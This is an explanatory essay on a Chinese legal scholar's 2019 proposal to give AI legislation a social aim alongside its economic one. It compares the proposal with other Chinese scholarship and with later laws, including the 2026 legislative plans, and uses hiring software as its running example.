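Long's work on data began with the companies that collect it, but he addresses his work on AI to lawmakers. In *人工智能立法的“技术—社会+经济”范式* (2019), which Wuhan University's journal of philosophy and social sciences posted on 27 December, he argues that China should use AI legislation to change the purpose of technology law as a whole. Little is recorded about his education, but the journal's author note lists a doctorate in law, without naming the university.

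Chinese legal scholars were already writing a great deal about AI. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019) dated the boom in criminal law research on AI to 2017 and suggested that the government's AI development plan had encouraged it. Liu thought much of the work was poor because scholars were attaching "AI" to any branch of law, inventing problems and presenting policy questions as theory. Long's article could be criticized for presenting policy as theory, since how to legislate is largely a policy question. The complaint about attaching "AI" to any branch of law fits it less well, because Long used AI to make a claim about technology law in general.

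### The two paradigms

Long uses "paradigm" to mean the basic aim and structure of a body of legislation. He calls the existing one the technology–economy paradigm. He says that it developed in the modern era and that its single aim is to get new technology into use and make the economy grow. He accepts that it achieved this for two or three hundred years.

Long has two reasons for wanting to replace it. The first, which applies to all technology, is that lawmakers focused so heavily on economic results that they neglected the effects on society, and the risks grew steadily more serious. The second is specific to AI, which Long thinks has a stronger social side than any earlier technology because it could disrupt so much and has cognitive abilities.

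The point about cognitive abilities is the more interesting of the two. A steam engine replaces muscle while a person still decides how to use it, but software that screens loan applications takes over part of a decision about another person. This is probably why Long links AI to a concern for "human value" (人的价值性), roughly, that people matter in themselves and not only for what they produce.

Long's replacement is the technology–society + economy paradigm, which keeps the economic aim and adds a social one. He calls this a double structure. In the article's abstract, he mentions four principles for the new legislation but doesn't name them there or explain which aim should give way when the two conflict. Legislators would need to know this because almost any social requirement costs somebody money.

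### A hiring system under each paradigm

Software that ranks job applicants shows the difference. This example and the duties below illustrate Long's idea but are not his own.

| Stage | Technology–economy paradigm | What the social aim adds |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Intellectual property rights and subsidies encourage the developer | The developer tests whether the rankings put women, older people or other groups at a disadvantage |
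| Sale | The developer and the employer agree how well the software must work | The developer warns the employer about what the software judges badly |
| Use | The employer chooses whatever fills posts quickly and cheaply | The employer tells applicants about the software and collects only data relevant to the job |
| Rejection | The employer owes the applicant nothing further | The applicant can ask for reasons and for a person to decide |

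The rules in the middle column concern the developer and the employer. The applicant has the most to lose but has no part in their contract. The extra duties give the applicant some protection and also make the software more expensive to build and use.

China has since enacted some of these duties. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and can reject it if software alone made it. Organisations must also assess the effects on people before making automated decisions. It is unknown whether Long influenced these rules.

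The duty to explain may be hard to fulfil. In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei Xiaying (梅夏英, 2025), a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argues that ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability don't yet form a consistent theory. Mei thinks they won't until researchers can open the "black box" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. An employer might honestly report an applicant's score without knowing what produced it. The right to a human decision is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to understand the software, though a busy recruiter could still approve every ranking without looking.

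### Whether the history holds

Long's history is too simple if "technology law" means all law about technology. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours in textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce the limits. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of steam vehicles on the road, and it did not promote economic growth. China has had an environmental protection law since 1979 and a Product Quality Law since 1993.

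The history is more convincing if Long means only the laws written to promote research and its application. Patent law, for example, mainly rewards inventions for being new and useful, and rarely refuses protection on moral grounds. But then the neglect of society looks more like a division of labour, in which some laws encouraged factories and others dealt with the injuries and smoke that factories caused. Long would need to show that this division no longer works.

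The law on faulty products gives Long some support. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) examines the difficulties AI creates for this law. A product need not be a physical object, and even the information an AI system produces might count as one. Producers can normally defend themselves by showing that a fault arose only after the sale, but this defence is awkward to apply to a system that keeps learning and receiving updates. It can also be hard to tell whether the system or its user caused the harm. The article proposes that courts should sometimes presume the causal link, and that producers of some systems should have to monitor them after sale.

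The article's solution to these serious problems is to revise the Product Quality Law while drafting an AI law, so that the two fit together. This is less radical than a new paradigm, and it suggests that lawmakers can repair the old division of labour, at least for products that injure people. Long's case is stronger where the harm is to someone's standing or chances in life, as with the rejected applicant, because product law was not designed for that.

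*论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) makes nearly the opposite complaint about Chinese law. It finds that China has treated AI partly as a technology and industry to develop and partly as a source of information content to control, and it objects that the second approach applies controls meant for content to a productive force. If this is correct, part of China's AI law has paid too little attention to growth. This shows that growth was not the only aim of the law Long wanted to change, but it doesn't refute him, because controlling content is different from protecting a job applicant.

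The two-sided approach was not new either. Zhang Shouwen (张守文, 2019) of Peking University had argued early that year, in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制*, that the law should promote the benefits of the AI industry and restrict or ban its harms. Zhang listed development plans, taxes, finance, competition law and consumer protection as the tools for doing so. Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2019), Long's colleague at Beihang, also wrote of a paradigm shift in *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革*. Yu argued that technology now shapes the conditions in which law operates, and warned that large information companies were using intellectual property law to control how people produce and consume information. Long's own contribution was the claim about a long span of history and the emphasis on human value.

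### What Long kept from civil law

Most civil lawyers approached AI through the rights they already knew. Wang Liming (王利明, 2018) did so in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, which covers AI's effects on personality rights, data property, intellectual property and liability for harm. China was still drafting its Civil Code, and Wang wanted the code to include suitable rules while leaving room for the technology to develop. A practical advantage of this approach is that it leads to claims an injured person can bring in court.

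Long's article is less concerned with litigation, but it keeps some habits of civil law. Its new paradigm names society before the economy, much as his draft General Part put persons before property, though the resemblance is suggestive at most.

His 2018 article on company data is a closer predecessor, but in it public interests only limited a private right from outside. This changed considerably a year later, when the social aim became one of the structure's two parts.

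The kind of harm had also changed. A civil claim usually needs an identifiable victim, an identifiable defendant and a loss that has already happened. A hiring system might slightly reduce the chances of thousands of people, none of whom could prove they would otherwise have got the job. Preventing this requires testing the system before it is used and a regulator who can ask to see the results. Long probably knew this kind of law from his school's work for ministries.

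Around 2020 Long also wrote about AI legislation in terms of the "iteration" of technology law (科技法迭代), which seems to be much the same idea of one generation of law replacing another. It is unknown who he thinks should pay for harm caused by AI, or whether he thinks an AI system could ever be a legal person.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, reached the public after these articles appeared. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. In *人工智能的法律探究*, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (金杜律师事务所, 2024) describes them as the country's first legislation specifically on generative AI, with duties for both providers and users. The measures encourage innovation and also require providers to act against discrimination, for instance when choosing training data. This combination resembles Long's double structure, but his view of the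 measures is unknown.

### The debate on an AI law

The Interim Measures are administrative rules, which rank below a statute. Scholars soon began to draft a full AI law, much as they had drafted versions of the Civil Code. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang, Yang and colleagues, including Zhao Jingwu of Beihang, offered a separate draft in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

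Beihang's social science journal then held a written forum, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, to which Yang Jianjun and colleagues (杨建军, 2024) contributed. The editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules. The forum describes AI as having both technical and social attributes, so by then Long's starting point was hardly controversial. Two of the eight contributors came from Beihang, but Long was not among them.

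Zhang Linghan (张凌寒, 2024), a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who worked on the scholars' draft, argues in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* that the law should aim to promote development, while its detailed design should be human-centred. Long makes the social requirement part of the aim. The difference matters because courts and officials often use a statute's purpose to interpret unclear duties. If the law's stated aim is development, a company that sells hiring software has a better argument for reading a duty to test for bias narrowly.

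Zhang Linghan also wants the law to take a "general provisions" form (总则式), with the regulatory system improved in stages. The legislature used the same term for the General Provisions of the Civil Law. Such a law suits a technology that changes quickly, though it may give a rejected job applicant little to rely on until more specific rules follow.

Lin Huanmin (林洹民, 2024) comes closer to Long in *论人工智能立法的基本路径*. Lin thinks an AI law has to be both a law for technology and a law for applications. As a law for technology, it should respect researchers' freedom, build ethics into their work and remove obstacles. As a law for applications, it should deal with the consequences of using AI in different settings. For this, Lin proposes new rights and flexible methods such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Lin's division is more useful to a legislator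 than Long's because it gives some idea of where each aim should apply. The developer of the hiring software would be fairly free in its research, and the stricter duties would begin when an employer used the software on real people.

Wang Yi (王怡, 2026) doubts that balancing such aims can work at all. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang argues that AI legislation has been stuck for years between efficiency, safety and innovation, and proposes trust as the purpose that would unite them. People will use AI more willingly if they trust it, but companies have to pay for the tests that earn that trust. Someone must still decide how much testing is enough, which requires balancing the same aims.

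Mei disagrees with Long about timing and thinks conditions are not yet fully ready for a unified AI law. Mei argues that lawmakers have not finished changing how they think, that law can respond to technology only late and to a limited extent, and that a unified law for a new field should be both original and systematic. Long wanted AI legislation to lead the change in thinking rather than wait for it. They are closer on substance. Mei wants humans to remain in charge of their relationship with machines, under principles that include putting humans first and not treating AI as human.

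Events since 2019 have mostly supported Mei's view on timing. Regulators have dealt with problems one at a time, often through rules with a clear social purpose. In April 2026, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions. The measures treat users' emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, according to a University of Cologne blog. Long would presumably welcome this concern for people, and his paradigm doesn't strictly need a single statute, since it could guide a series of smaller ones.

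Supporters of this gradual approach think it suits the technology. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* describes how rules on self-driving cars and financial AI grew from local experiments into national standards, with requirements on data and public safety introduced along the way. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps". But this approach can produce rules that overlap or leave gaps, which Wang Yi says has already happened in China.

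### AI legislation in late 2026

A comprehensive AI law is now on the official agenda. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China to Accelerate Legislative Research on AI, Low-altitude Economy* (2026). In its plan for the year, published on 11 May, the State Council called for quicker progress on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The National People's Congress Standing Committee was more cautious. In its own plan, published the same day, it told the responsible bodies to do research and drafting but left the timing of any debate open.

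Two scholars discussed these plans in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences supported making rules for separate fields first and a unified law when conditions allow. Zhi wanted the law to give innovation a prominent place, prevent algorithmic discrimination and protect fair employment. Dai Xin of Peking University thought the law should set out which social values the whole industry must consider, and who has the power to decide what. Dai's proposal has much in common with Long's social aim, but it also covers who decides, which Long's double structure doesn't specify by itself.

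Local legislatures have meanwhile gone ahead with their own AI regulations, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) treats these as a trial for later rules on AI safety. China still had no comprehensive AI law in early November, when 新京报 (2026) reported that Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice had called for progress on AI legislation. He spoke at a Beijing conference for the centenary of UNIDROIT, an international body that works to harmonise private law between countries.

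Long's view of the 2026 plans is unknown, but they cover a subject he worked on earlier. The State Council's plan also calls for better legislation on data and property rights as common elements of AI. Zhi listed the lawful use of training data, data ownership and the sharing of income from data among the priorities for the next three to five years, and said the shortage of rules held the industry back most in these areas.
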